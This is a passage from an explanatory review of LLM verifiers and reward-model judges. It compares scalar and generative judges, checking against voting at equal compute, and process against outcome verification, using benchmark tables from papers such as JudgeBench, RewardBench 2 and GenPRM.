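Zhou and colleagues then compared GPT-4o with the much weaker Qwen2.5-7B as verifiers for filtering solutions. GPT-4o's advantage was clearest on problems of medium difficulty with solutions from weak or mid-strength models. It shrank on very easy problems, where both verifiers accept correct solutions, and on very hard ones, where neither is reliable. It also shrank when a strong model had written the solutions, because both verifiers missed most of the errors. The weak verifier was a good substitute only when verification helped little, raising the share of correct solutions by about ten percentage points or less.

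Where verification works, it can partly make up for using a smaller model to write the answers. On 181 fairly easy mathematics problems, Gemma2-9B's accuracy was 10.3 percentage points lower than Gemma2-27B's. After GPT-4o filtered both models' solutions, the gap fell to 2.5 points.

These models all date from 2024 or 2025. Difficulty is relative to what they could solve, so for current models the useful middle range has presumably moved to harder problems.

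### Errors a judge doesn't know enough to see

When two answers differ only in the year they give for a minor treaty, a judge that never learned the year cannot work it out by writing more or taking more votes. A larger model pretrained on more text may have stored the year. A preference label from an annotator who looked it up may also supply it.

Suppose an answer contains the line 17 × 24 = 418. A judge might miss the error in a single pass, but it can multiply, and one line of working gives the correct product, 408. Reasoning helps here because the judge already has the knowledge it needs.

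Many errors fall between the two. A judge might not know the treaty's date but know which war it ended and when that war ended. Longer reasoning can then rule out an impossible year. So thinking longer can sometimes make up for a missing fact, but only if the judge knows enough related facts.

JudgeBench, a benchmark of difficult pairs in which one answer is objectively right, makes it possible to check this. Liu and colleagues compared their 8-billion scalar model with OpenAI's o3-mini, a reasoning model with adjustable effort (July 2025):

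| Judge | Knowledge | Reasoning | Mathematics | Coding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3-mini, low effort | 63.0 | 69.4 | 83.4 | 83.3 |
| o3-mini, medium effort | 62.3 | 86.7 | 85.7 | 92.9 |
| o3-mini, high effort | 67.5 | 89.8 | 87.5 | 100 |
| Skywork-V2, Llama 8B | 76.6 | 75.5 | 89.3 | 78.6 |

Raising o3-mini's effort from low to high added 20.4 points on reasoning and 16.7 on coding, but only 4.5 on knowledge. The scalar model, which writes no reasoning, beat o3-mini's highest setting by 9.1 points on knowledge and lost by 14.3 on reasoning and 21.4 on coding. These results roughly fit the argument. Extra thinking caught errors that the scalar model missed despite training on 26 million preference pairs, while those pairs and the base model supplied facts that thinking did not. Mathematics fits less well because the scalar model scored slightly higher there, but its lead is only one pair out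 of 56.

*Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning Models Is Not Effective for Knowledge-Intensive Tasks Yet* (2025) tested 14 reasoning models on factual questions without letting them look anything up. For most of them, more computation did not consistently raise accuracy or reduce invented answers. Some models used the extra reasoning to make up details that supported their first guess. In a judge, this would raise confidence without improving accuracy.

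Lack of knowledge also affects verification in mathematics, because verifiers tend to solve the problem themselves and compare results. Zhou and colleagues found that when GPT-4o rejected correct solutions to hard problems, 39.1% of the rejections contained a mistake in its own working. They also found that long reasoning helped two Qwen3 models detect errors on easier problems, but the models still accepted fewer correct solutions as problems got harder and still had difficulty finding errors made by strong models.

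If missing information is the cause, providing it should help more than adding votes. *When Answer Evaluation Misleads Confidence Selection* (2026) notes that judges without a reference answer tend to accept too many wrong answers. The best small judge in *SLMJury* was right almost 90% of the time when given the reference answer.

*Skill-RM* (Chen, Jiang et al., June 2026) tested this with a judge that can consult a library of criteria and checking tools. Giving the judge, Qwen3.5-27B, material specific to each question, such as references, raised its JudgeBench score from 82.1 to 89.7. How the judge received the material also mattered. Pasting everything into an ordinary judge's prompt raised its JudgeBench score from 80.8 to 86.6 but lowered its RM-Bench score from 89.8 to 74.9.

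### Saturated and contaminated benchmarks

Some of the benchmarks behind these comparisons no longer separate good judges well. One is RewardBench, on which DeepSeek's 27-billion and 671-billion-parameter judges scored close together. The best Skywork model had reached 97.8 on it by July 2025. Among 31 open reward models, going from about 80 to over 90 on RewardBench did not reliably improve scores on newer tests. In October 2024, *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* found that, among top models, higher RewardBench scores were associated with worse results in training.

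Training data may also overlap with test questions, and developers can spread this contamination when they reuse each other's data. *Better Reward Models Are Not Always Less Biased* (2026) notes that INF-ORM, a 70-billion-parameter scalar model with a RewardBench score of 95.0, was trained on data related to that of an earlier 8-billion-parameter Skywork model. In July 2025, 16 of the top 20 models on RewardBench shared a base model or very similar training data, so their high scores are not independent of one another.

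RM-Bench is also close to its ceiling, since the best Skywork model scored 96.0 on it. Its mathematics and programming prompts come from public collections, and Skywork's data come from more than 40 public sources, so they may overlap. *Probing Preference Representations* (2025) raises the same concern about both benchmarks. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) tries to limit contamination by choosing tests based on their release dates relative to the base model's.

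Malik and colleagues designed RewardBench 2 partly to avoid these problems. About 70% of its 1,865 prompts are previously unreleased questions from real users, and they checked the prompts for overlap with 20 widely used evaluations. The benchmark also covers skills that the first version did not, such as following an exact instruction ("answer without the letter u").

Ties, a new subset in RewardBench 2, tests the size of score differences as well as their direction. For the prompt "Name a color of the rainbow", the model should score every right answer above every wrong one, and the gap between right and wrong answers should be larger than the spread among the right ones. This is difficult for small scalar models. In July 2025, the 0.6-billion-parameter Skywork model scored 34.0 on Ties, while the 8-billion Llama version scored 81.2.

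### Scalar and generative judges in 2026

Chen and colleagues compared both kinds of judge in June 2026. The table adds Skywork's experimental 8-billion model, which also trained on the reversed pairs, with its scores from July 2025:

| Judge | Kind | RewardBench 2 | RM-Bench | JudgeBench | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-V2, 8B, with reversed pairs | Scalar | 86.5 | 96.0 | 83.4 | 88.6 |
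| Skill-RM, Qwen3.5-27B | Generative, with tools | 85.0 | 91.5 | 82.1 | 86.2 |
| Skywork-V2, Llama 8B | Scalar | 84.1 | 92.8 | 80.0 | 85.6 |
| Qwen3.5-27B, prompted | Generative | 81.1 | 89.8 | 80.8 | 83.9 |
| Reward Reasoning Model, 32B | Generative | 70.1 | 85.4 | 76.0 | 77.2 |
| INF-ORM, 70B | Scalar | 76.5 | 75.4 | 70.2 | 74.0 |
| RM-R1, 32B | Generative | 71.0 | 83.9 | 56.1 | 70.4 |

An 8-billion-parameter scalar model from 2025 still scored higher. But other scalar models are near the bottom of the table, so data and base model matter more here than whether a judge writes out its reasoning. *Fast-Slow Thinking RM* (March 2026) reports a closer comparison. A 14-billion-parameter generative judge scored 85.9 on RM-Bench, against 82.6 for the Qwen3 8-billion-parameter version of Skywork-V2, but Skywork-V2 scored higher on RewardBench, 93.7 to 92.1.

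These rankings are weak evidence about the strongest current models, because the only proprietary judges in Chen and colleagues' main comparison are GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, both from 2024. In mid-2025, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 89.8 on the mathematics part of RewardBench 2, compared with 77.6 for the 8-billion-parameter Skywork model, although Skywork led overall by 84.1 to 79.5.

Skywork's lead also disappeared on a newer test. IF-RewardBench asks judges to rank answers by how well they follow instructions, and scores agreement with the correct ranking from 0 (unrelated) to 1 (identical). In June 2026, Chen and colleagues listed these averages:

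| Judge | Agreement |
|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash, prompted | 0.513 |
| Qwen3.5-27B, prompted | 0.411 |
| Skywork-V2, Llama 8B, scalar | 0.133 |
| Reward Reasoning Model, 32B, generative | 0.072 |
| RM-R1, 32B, generative | 0.052 |
| Qwen2.5-72B, prompted | 0.048 |

Both kinds of specially trained judge did badly on this test, though the scalar one scored slightly higher than the two that reason in writing. RM-R1, which builds on a Qwen2.5 model, scored about the same as Qwen2.5-72B, a larger model with no judge training. Qwen3.5-27B, a newer and much smaller general model, scored more than eight times as high as Qwen2.5-72B. On this test, a newer base model helped far more than either 26 million preference pairs or reinforcement learning on an older one.

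## Comparing verifiers at equal computing cost

Benchmarks such as RewardBench do not account for how much computation each verdict takes. This matters when a user samples many solutions to a problem and keeps one, because the computation spent on checking could have produced more solutions. Claim (c) is that extra judging computation gives better results without increasing total computation. In this setting, it depends on whether checking solutions raises accuracy more than using the same computation to sample extra ones and take the most common answer.

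### Counting solutions and checks

Singhi, Bansal and colleagues (2025), in *When To Solve, When To Verify*, put both kinds of spending on one scale. A language model with P parameters does about 2P arithmetic operations for each token it writes. Suppose it writes S solutions of T tokens each and then checks every solution V times, and each check is λ times as long as a solution. The total is

2P × (S × T + S × V × λT) = 2PT × S(1 + λV)

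One solution costs 2PT, so the cost measured in solutions is

C = S(1 + λV)

Self-consistency uses no checks, so V is 0 and C equals S. With λ = 2 and 32 checks per solution, each solution takes 1 + 2 × 32 = 65 units of compute. Eight solutions therefore take 520 units, the same as 520 unchecked solutions. Zhang and colleagues originally compared methods at equal numbers of solutions, which left out the 512 units used for checking.

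The formula assumes that the same model writes and checks solutions, and it omits the compute used to read text. Singhi and colleagues took λ = 2 from their token limits (1,024 for a solution and 2,048 for a check), not from measured lengths. If the checks usually stopped well short of their limit, the formula overstates the compute they used.

### When checking overtakes voting

In the main experiment, Llama-3.1-8B wrote up to 256 solutions to each of 128 MATH problems. A copy of the model, fine-tuned as a generative verifier, checked each solution up to 32 times, and best-of-N picked the solution with the highest average score. This method matched the accuracy of self-consistency with a quarter as many solutions. But self-consistency was more accurate when both methods used the same amount of computation, and the verifier needed 8 times as much to match it.

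Self-consistency stopped improving at around 128 solutions. The verifier kept improving and eventually beat self-consistency's best result by 3.8%, with 128 times the computation. Singhi and colleagues found the same pattern with other models and tests:

| Model and test | Verifier | Compute needed to match self-consistency | Gain over self-consistency's best | Compute needed for that gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
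| Llama-3.1-8B, MATH | Fine-tuned | 8× | 3.8% | 128× |
| Qwen-2.5-7B, MATH | Fine-tuned | 64× | 5.4% | 512× |
| Llama-3.3-70B, MATH | Prompted | 4× | 1.7% | 64× |
| QwQ-32B, AIME 2025 | Prompted | 4× | 2.5% | 16× |
| Llama-3.1-8B, AIME 2024 | Fine-tuned | 16× | Almost double | 256× |
| Llama-3.3-70B, GPQA | Prompted | – | 2.5% | 256× |

GPQA is a set of graduate-level multiple-choice questions in physics, chemistry and biology. QwQ-32B is the only reasoning model in the table, and it needed the smallest increase in computation to get ahead. But most of these gains are small. If they are in percentage points, a gain of 3.8% on 128 problems is about five problems, and a gain of 2.5% on the 30 problems in AIME 2025 is less than one.

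The verifier's advantage over self-consistency was larger on harder problems, which makes sense because correct answers to hard problems are often too rare to win a vote. On the most difficult level of MATH, the verifier beat self-consistency by up to 30% in relative terms. It nearly doubled the score on AIME 2024, although it had trained only on the easier MATH problems. But an 8-billion-parameter model of that generation solves few AIME problems, so doubling its score can mean solving only a few more.

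In these tests, claim (c) therefore holds only at large compute budgets. While extra solutions still improve the vote, generating them is a better use of compute than checking. Once the vote has levelled off, only checking helps. Singhi and colleagues may have overestimated the budget at which checking becomes the better choice, because they used the generative verifier only for best-of-N and never combined its scores with the vote.

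### Better verifiers and better budgets

Singhi and colleagues also compared the fine-tuned 8-billion-parameter verifier with the same model when only prompted to check solutions. The fine-tuned verifier reached the same accuracy on MATH with up to 16 times less computation, and its best accuracy was higher. They created the training data in much the same way as Zhang and colleagues, with GPT-4o checking four of Llama's solutions to each of 7,500 problems. This training run was fairly modest, and it does not have to be repeated for each new problem.

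They then measured how best to divide a growing budget. For Llama-3.1-8B on MATH, the best numbers of solutions and checks per solution followed

S ∝ C^0.57 and V ∝ C^0.39

With ten times the compute, one should write about 3.7 times as many solutions and check each about 2.5 times as often. For Qwen-2.5-7B, the number of solutions should grow as compute to the power 0.75, and the number of checks per solution as compute to the power 0.32. For Llama-3.3-70B, the exponents were 0.69 and 0.43. Solutions should grow faster than checks in all three cases, but the rates vary a lot.

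In *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, Iyengar (2026) argues that no fixed rule of this kind is safe. He tested several on mathematics, science and programming tasks, including one adapted from Singhi and colleagues' exponents. Each fell at least 2.5 points behind the best possible allocation in some setting. His method measures the solver's and verifier's error rates on a small set of problems with known answers and uses them to calculate how to allocate the available compute. It came within 0.8 points of the best allocation.

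The verifier's error rates matter because they limit what extra solutions can achieve. Let p be the share of solutions that are right, τ the chance that the verifier accepts a right one, and f the chance that it accepts a wrong one. If the user submits a random accepted solution, the success rate on a problem approaches

τp / (τp + f(1 − p))

as the number of solutions grows. With p = 0.3, τ = 0.95 and f = 0.6, the limit is about 40%, however many solutions the user samples.

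More checks can make this worse. If this lenient verifier has a 60% chance of accepting any given wrong solution, a majority vote over many checks will accept nearly all of them, along with nearly all the right ones. The success rate falls to 30%, the same as picking at random. Iyengar proves that, with many solutions, extra checks reduce success whenever voting raises the acceptance rate of wrong solutions by a larger factor than that of right ones. Real language-model judges met this condition on a set of 500 MATH problems, where a third of the wrong answers were accepted by at least six of eight judges, but not on GPQA.

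### Adding a scalar verifier to the vote

A scalar verifier adds little compute because it generates no text. Montgomery and colleagues trained one with 1.5 billion parameters, using a Bradley-Terry loss, to score solutions from a 32-billion-parameter model. Generating 32 solutions to an AIME 2025 problem took 2.0 × 10¹⁶ arithmetic operations on average. Scoring all 32 added 2.0%, while checking each once with Heimdall, a 32-billion-parameter generative verifier, added over 150%.

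The difference in time was even larger. On a single H100 processor, generating the 32 solutions took about 24 minutes and scoring them took 1.7 seconds, while checking each one twice with a generative verifier took 57 minutes.

Part of this gap comes from model size. A scalar verifier with 32 billion parameters would need roughly 20 times as much computation as the small one, or about 40% of the computation used to generate the solutions. That would still be much less than one generative check per solution requires.

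On its own, the cheap verifier was worse than voting on AIME, as the first section described. Montgomery and colleagues therefore combined the two in two ways, both of which first group the solutions by final answer. Weighted self-consistency adds up the scores in each group and picks the answer with the largest sum. Pessimistic verification averages the scores in each group instead and subtracts a penalty for small groups:

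value of an answer = average score − α × ln N / (n + 1)

Here N is the total number of solutions, n is the number that gave this answer, and α sets the size of the penalty. The researchers used α = 0.5. When α is 0, only the average score counts, and as α grows, the method approaches ordinary self-consistency.

Here is an invented example with 32 solutions and three different final answers:

| Final answer | Solutions | Highest score | Average score | Sum of scores | Average minus penalty |
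|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70 | 16 | 0.80 | 0.40 | 6.4 | 0.30 |
| 75 | 12 | 0.90 | 0.65 | 7.8 | 0.52 |
| 81 | 4 | 0.95 | 0.70 | 2.8 | 0.35 |

Self-consistency picks 70, the most common answer. Best-of-N picks 81 because of one very high score. Both combined methods pick 75, which is fairly common and also scores well.

Weighted self-consistency sums scores, so its result depends on their zero point, which Bradley-Terry training does not determine. Adding 1 to every score in the example would change the sums to 22.4, 19.8 and 6.8, and the answer 70 would win. Montgomery and colleagues limited this problem by penalising large scores in training, which keeps them centred near zero. Pessimistic verification avoids it because adding a constant raises every answer's average score equally.

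With 32 solutions per problem, the combined methods beat both voting and best-of-N on all four tests:

| Method | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | LiveBench Math | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-consistency | 83.4 | 66.6 | 67.0 | 63.5 |
| Best-of-N | 79.1 | 60.8 | 64.1 | 63.9 |
| Weighted self-consistency | 85.6 | 68.8 | 67.5 | 65.0 |
| Pessimistic verification | 85.5 | 69.1 | 67.8 | 65.6 |

Gains of 0.5 to 2.5 points over self-consistency are modest, but they cost almost nothing.

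The researchers also compared Heimdall, using pessimistic verification, with the scalar verifier at equal total compute on AIME 2025. With one check per solution, Heimdall never matched the scalar methods, even with 128 solutions. With two checks, it overtook them at about 2.2 × 10¹⁶ operations, or 22.5 minutes on one processor. That is enough compute for about 34 solutions with scalar scores, or eight or nine solutions with two generative checks each. This is a modest amount, so a strong generative verifier that also uses the vote can become worthwhile at a much smaller budget than Singhi and colleagues' figures suggest.

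The largest lead that Montgomery and colleagues report for the scalar methods is 15.3 points, at a budget of 13.8 minutes. By their timings, Heimdall can barely check two solutions in that time, while the scalar verifier can choose among 16. At 15.7 minutes, Heimdall can check about four, and the lead is only 2.8 points.

### Tasks without a countable answer

Self-consistency and both combined methods need final answers that a program can group, such as numbers or multiple-choice letters. Two correct essays or pieces of code will rarely be identical, so there is no most common answer. Even in mathematics, the program has to treat 1/2 and 0.5 as the same answer.

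*When Is Proof-Step Verification Worth Its Cost?* (Gupta, Slivinski and colleagues, 2026) compares step-by-step checking with self-consistency on GPQA at an equal computing budget. The checking system rewrites a solution as separate steps, has language models check each one, and gives an answer only if every step passes. On 100 questions, it wrote about as much text as eight ordinary solutions. Self-consistency, which takes a vote among solutions, used eight per question and was set to answer only when agreement was high, so that both methods answered 35% of the questions. The checked answers were right 87.6% of the time and the voted ones 82.9%. The 95% interval for the difference runs from −8.2 to 18.5 points, so this test doesn't establish which method is better.

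In programming, the baseline for a verifier often has to be a single attempt. *$V_1$* (2026) had GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI, write 16 programs for each problem and then compare them in pairs. On hard problems, accuracy rose from 40.2% for a single attempt to 63.9%. Sampling more programs would not give that gain without some way to choose among them. But pairwise checking can take a lot of compute, since 16 programs form 120 pairs. *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning LLMs* (Hariri, Chen and colleagues, 2026) therefore treats the number of candidates and the number of judge calls as separate budgets.

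Voting also leaves much room for improvement when the most common answer is wrong. In Iyengar's data, the most common answer from Llama-3-8B was right on about 43% of MATH problems, but the samples included at least one correct solution for 98% of them. A perfect verifier would therefore more than double the score. Real verifiers close only part of that gap, because the most common wrong answers are often also the most convincing.

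Checking finished solutions cannot help if the solver never produces a correct one. *Verifier-Guided Self-Consistency* (Fadeeva, Li and colleagues, 2026) instead uses a verifier while the solver is writing. The solver proposes a next step, and the method is more likely to keep it if one scalar model rates the step as correct and another predicts that it will lead to a right answer. The method settles on a step after at most five proposals. It produces several solutions this way and takes the most common answer. Average accuracy was higher than with the usual methods, and the solver wrote fewer tokens. But the solver's token count leaves out the compute used by the scalar models, which had 7 billion parameters in the main experiment, compared with 1.5 billion for the solver.

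A strong verifier might also be more useful as the solver. *Selecting or Solving?* (2026) found cases in video reasoning where the verifier was more accurate when it answered the question itself than when it chose among candidate answers. Answering directly also saved the compute needed to read the candidates. On the paper's main test, verification was worth the extra compute only when voting left room for improvement and the verifier was both clearly stronger than the solver and from a different model family.

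### What the proof in favour of verification covers

Setlur, Rajaraman and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Test-Time Compute Without Verification or RL is Suboptimal*, prove that the advantage of methods that use verification grows with test-time compute. They compare these methods with "verifier-free" ones, which train a model to imitate successful solutions from an expert. The verifier-based methods instead sample solutions from the model itself, label them right or wrong, and learn from the labels. The theorem does not cover self-consistency, so it does not contradict Singhi and colleagues.

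Let H be the number of tokens the model may use on a problem and n the number of training examples. The model earns a point for every token of its budget that remains once it has reached the right answer, so quick solutions earn more. Both kinds of method fall short of the best possible expert, by amounts that grow as follows:

imitation: at least in proportion to H / √n, in the worst case

verification: at most in proportion to H / n

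If the amount of training data n grows in proportion to the token budget H, the first shortfall grows like √H and the second stays constant. Ignoring constants, the shortfalls are 10 and 1 when H = n = 100, and 20 and 1 when H = n = 400.

The result holds under two conditions. First, the model's successful solutions must vary widely in how many tokens they use, which makes an expert hard to imitate from a limited number of examples. Second, a reasonable share of the model's attempts must be clearly better than its average on the same problem, because otherwise there are no good attempts for the labels to identify. Setlur and colleagues found that common pretrained models meet both conditions.

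The labels can come from a simple rule that compares final answers, so the theorem does not require a learned verifier, let alone one that writes out its reasoning. The theorem is a good argument for reinforcement learning over imitation, but it doesn't show that having a verifier write out its reasoning helps more than extra votes at test time.

### One judgement for all the candidates

Much of the cost in Singhi and colleagues' formula comes from checking every solution separately. A generative selector instead reads all the candidates in one prompt, compares them in writing and picks the best. In *Learning Generative Selection for Best-of-N*, Toshniwal, Ficek and colleagues (2026) trained selectors with only 1.7 billion parameters, using reinforcement learning that rewards choosing a correct solution. They trained the mathematics selector on 37,000 problems that the solver got right less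 than half the time.

These are the results for choosing among eight solutions from a 1.7-billion-parameter solver. HMMT is another mathematics competition:

| Method | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | HMMT 2025 | LiveCodeBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single attempt | 45.4 | 37.9 | 25.0 | 33.5 |
| Most common answer | 63.3 | 52.6 | 25.0 | – |
| 1.7B selector, prompted | 48.8 | 38.3 | 26.7 | 34.7 |
| 1.7B selector, trained on mathematics | 65.0 | 54.2 | 36.3 | 36.5 |
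| 8B selector, prompted | 65.8 | 55.4 | 38.8 | 41.2 |
| Perfect selector | 70.0 | 60.0 | 53.3 | 45.6 |

On AIME, the small selector did much worse than voting before training, even though it used more computation. Training brought it close to the 8-billion-parameter selector in mathematics, but not in programming. After training, its lead over voting on the two AIME tests was smaller than the variation between runs, but its 11-point lead on HMMT was much clearer. It also beat voting on HMMT, 56.3% to 50.0%, when selecting among solutions from a stronger, 8-billion-parameter solver.

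This comparison again uses equal numbers of solutions, which favours the selector, but the bias is far smaller than with 32 checks per solution. If writing the judgement takes as much computation as writing one solution, and reading the eight candidates takes at most as much as writing them, the total is at most 17 times the computation for one solution, compared with 520 times for eight solutions with 32 checks each. A fair test would compare the selector with a vote over up to 17 solutions, which Toshniwal and colleagues did not run.

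### Checking only the solutions that matter

Verifiers can also save computation by skipping checks that would not change which solution is chosen. *LLM-as-an-Improver* (2026) describes a verifier that first judges every candidate once on each of several criteria. It then uses the rest of its budget on uncertain judgements about candidates near the top of the ranking, preferring judgements that need less computation. *Adaptive Test-Time Compute Allocation via Learned Heuristics over Categorical Structure* (2026) applies selective checking to partial solutions. On MATH problems, checking everything took 64 verifier calls and gave 45.0% accuracy, while the selective version took 54 calls and reached 51.8%.

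Dughmi, Haghifam and Kalayci (2026), in *Adaptive Generate-Rank-Verify*, work out the best policy when a reward model that takes little compute scores every solution and a check that takes much more can confirm whether a solution is right. If the chance of passing at each score is known, the best policy is to check a solution only when that chance is above a threshold. Suppose generating and scoring a solution takes 1 unit of compute and checking it takes 10. Half the solutions have scores that imply a 60% chance of passing, and the other half have a 10% chance. Checking every solution takes 31 units on average before one passes, while checking only the promising half takes 20, even though it discards some correct solutions.

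In practice these chances are unknown and differ between problems. Dughmi and colleagues propose generating a few solutions, checking those with the highest scores, and then generating and checking more until one passes. This method requires only that solutions with higher scores be at least as likely to pass, so a Bradley-Terry model could rank them even though its scores have no fixed zero point. On problems with at least one correct sample, the most efficient fixed plan that always found a correct solution used 2.9 times as much computation as this method on HMMT and 5.5 times as much on LiveCodeBench.

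The checks in those experiments were exact because they compared answers with the known solution or ran hidden tests. A generative verifier would sometimes accept a wrong solution, which would end the search. If one replaced the exact check, the savings might therefore come with lower accuracy.

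## Which tasks benefit from written reasoning

Most of these comparisons with equal compute used mathematics and programming. Judge models also assess legal analysis, medical answers and short stories, and writing out their reasoning helps more with some tasks than others.

### Four verifiers in 14 subjects

An outcome verifier evaluates a solution as a whole. A process verifier evaluates each step and combines the results, for example by taking the lowest step score. Either type can be discriminative or generative. Lee and colleagues trained all four combinations from the same base model and compared them across 14 subject areas.

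The questions came from MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU with ten options per question and subjects from law to engineering. Llama-3.1-8B generated about 84,000 training solutions. The outcome verifiers were trained on labels for whether the final answer was correct, and the process verifiers on step labels from a 70-billion-parameter Llama model. The generative verifiers were trained to imitate checks written by QwQ-32B, and their scores were averaged over ten checks per solution.

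The table shows the percentage of questions answered correctly when verifiers with 14 billion parameters chose the best of 16 solutions:

| Model that wrote the solutions | Most common answer | Discriminative, outcome | Discriminative, process | Generative, outcome | Generative, process |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmolLM3-3B | 48.4 | 61.1 | 60.3 | 65.3 | 59.7 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 62.5 | 68.0 | 68.0 | 70.1 | 67.4 |
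| Llama-3.1-8B | 57.5 | 64.9 | 64.9 | 70.0 | 64.3 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 55.0 | 61.9 | 61.3 | 64.6 | 62.2 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 72.0 | 72.2 | 72.6 | 76.0 | 73.8 |

The generative outcome verifier came first in every row, 2.1 to 5.0 points ahead of the discriminative one. Lee and colleagues report no notable loss in any of the 14 subjects. They call the generative process verifier uncompetitive, which is a little harsh, since it came second in two of the five rows and last in the other three.

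The generative verifiers also needed less training data. When Lee and colleagues trained each verifier on a single subject, the discriminative ones became much less accurate, while the generative ones lost little accuracy. The generative verifiers were clearly better at judging solutions to separate medical and law exams, at least when the solutions came from SmolLM3-3B.

The discriminative verifiers were cross-entropy classifiers, not Bradley-Terry models, and only the generative verifiers were trained on written checks. The generative outcome verifier took over 100 times as long per solution (0.0571 seconds versus 0.0005).

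On long answers, *Long-form RewardBench* (2026) found that scalar models did better overall, but generative judges did better on mathematical reasoning, where most scalar models scored only around 70%. Generative judges don't always do better, even on questions with right answers. DeepSeek's Bradley-Terry model beat the company's generative judge on PPE correctness.

### Why judging step by step can fail

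Suppose a process verifier judges each step correctly 98% of the time. It accepts a correct five-step solution only if it accepts all five steps, which happens 90% of the time. For a correct solution with 30 steps, this falls to 55%.

Lee and colleagues prove a general version. If the score is the product of the step probabilities, its logarithm is a sum to which each step adds an error. Provided that errors in nearby steps don't cancel out too much, the expected squared error grows at least in proportion to the number of steps. For outcome verifiers they derive a limit that doesn't depend on length, but they assume that the spread of the errors doesn't either. The measurements are more convincing than this half of the proof. As solutions got longer, the process verifiers' accuracy fell considerably relative to that of the outcome verifiers.

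Process verifiers learn to treat everything after a mistake as wrong, although a solution can recover. In ProcessBench, a mathematics benchmark in which people have marked the faulty steps, 15.3% of solutions contained a faulty step but still reached the right answer. Process verifiers did particularly badly on these solutions, and those with 7 billion parameters did worse than those with 1.5 billion. Rejecting such a solution is a mistake if only the answer matters, but may be correct if someone intends to rely on the argument.

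Noisy labels are another possible cause. People labelled the steps in the mathematics training data, but a language model labelled them in the other subjects. When Lee and colleagues deliberately flipped some of the human labels, the discriminative process verifier got much worse, while the generative one was fairly robust. Wrong labels are therefore a better explanation for the discriminative verifier's results than for the generative one's.

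For the generative process verifier, they suspect the filtering of its training data. They kept a written check only if its verdicts matched the labels. An outcome check has to match one label, while a process check has to match every label up to the first error, which is hard in a long solution. Here are the results for some of the subjects:

| Subject | Outcome checks kept | Process checks kept | Length mismatch after process filtering |
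|---|---|---|---|
| Engineering | 37.0% | 13.5% | 12.7 |
| Chemistry | 71.9% | 30.1% | 6.9 |
| Physics | 77.0% | 34.2% | 6.0 |
| Mathematics | 70.3% | 30.8% | 4.7 |
| Law | 51.6% | 22.7% | 1.3 |
| Psychology | 28.3% | 22.8% | 0.7 |
| History | 28.4% | 26.0% | 0.6 |
| All 14 subjects | 51.1% | 28.0% | 3.1 |

The last column shows roughly how many steps, on average, the remaining training solutions differ in length from those in the test. The larger the mismatch in a subject, the less the generative process verifier tended to improve on choosing the most common answer (correlation −0.63).

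But this may not be the main cause. A looser filter kept 45.5% of the process checks and cut the mismatch from 3.1 to 2.0, yet accuracy rose only from 64.3% to 64.8%. The subjects with the largest mismatch, such as engineering and chemistry, may be those with the longest solutions, which are harder to judge step by step regardless of the training data.

### Step-by-step checking in mathematics

In *GenPRM*, Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025) used only mathematics and got much better results from a generative process verifier. For each step, the verifier writes an analysis and a short program to test the step, then reads the program's output and gives a verdict.

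To label the steps without human annotators, the researchers had a model finish each partial solution 32 to 128 times and counted how often it reached the known answer. A step counts as correct if the success rate after it is at least 80% of the rate before it. For example, if 60% of attempts succeed before a step, the step passes if 54% succeed after it (a ratio of 0.9) but fails if only 30% do. QwQ-32B then wrote the analyses and programs, and the researchers discarded any solution where its verdicts disagreed with the labels, which removed about 51% of the data.

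They tested the judges on ProcessBench, which asks for the first faulty step in a solution, if there is one. The score balances finding errors against accepting correct solutions:

| Judge | One judgement | 8 votes |
|---|---|---|
| 7B, verdicts without reasoning | 60.0 | – |
| GenPRM, 1.5B | 57.3 | 63.4 |
| GenPRM, 7B | 75.2 | 80.5 |
| GenPRM, 32B | 77.6 | 82.6 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM, 72B, scalar | 78.3 | – |

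Written reasoning added 15.2 points for the 7-billion-parameter judge, though training it to reason also added QwQ's analyses to the training data. Voting added another 5.3 points, more than it did for most judges of whole answers. It added only 2.3 points on grade-school problems but 7.0 on Omni-MATH's olympiad-level problems. Most of the improvement came from the written analysis. With eight votes, a judge trained to write only analyses scored 78.8, and adding programs raised this only to 80.5.

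With eight votes, the 7-billion-parameter judge beat a 72-billion-parameter scalar model, which supports claim (b) but probably not claim (c). Eight written judgements take less computation than one pass through the larger model only if each is shorter than about 1.2 times the combined length of the problem and solution. An analysis and a program for every step will usually be longer than that.

These results are compatible with those of Lee and colleagues, whose generative process verifier also beat both discriminative verifiers in mathematics. Their generative outcome verifier did slightly better still, but Zhao and colleagues did not compare their judge with a verifier of that kind. Mathematics also suits step-by-step checking unusually well, because known answers allow automatic labeling of steps and a program can test many of the steps. Steps in a historical argument generally can't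 be labeled or tested in these ways.

Judging individual steps, rather than only the whole solution, can also guide revision. A scalar score can trigger a revision but doesn't show what to change. Zhao and colleagues gave GenPRM's criticisms to two other models, which revised their solutions three times. The models' average accuracy on four mathematics tests rose from 45.7% to 51.5%, compared with 46.1% when they criticised their own work.

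### Verifiers for legal questions

Romano, Schwarz and Giofrè (2025), in *Evaluating the Role of Verifiers in Test-Time Scaling for Legal Reasoning Tasks*, tested seven verifiers on five sets of multiple-choice legal questions. All seven score text in a single pass, so the study doesn't test written reasoning, but it does show where a verifier has room to help.

With 16 solutions from Llama-3.1-70B, choosing the most common answer beat both verifier methods on three of the five tests, by a relative 0.5% to 4.7%. The verifiers were clearly better only on a law exam with 32 options per question, where their relative gains over the most common answer were 10.2% and 12.4%. Accuracy on that exam was only about 20%, so even the larger gain was roughly two percentage points. A generative verifier would have to do considerably better than this to justify its extra compute.

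Romano and colleagues also found that process verifiers chose better answers than outcome verifiers of similar size, even when they scored only finished solutions. Lee and colleagues found that discriminative process and outcome verifiers performed about equally well. Their comparison is better controlled because both kinds of verifier had the same base model and training questions, while Romano and colleagues used ready-made process verifiers with different training data. Size and legal training also mattered in the legal study, where a 70-billion-parameter outcome verifier trained partly on legal texts could beat an 8-billion-parameter process verifier even at guiding solutions step by step.

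### More criteria or a deeper check

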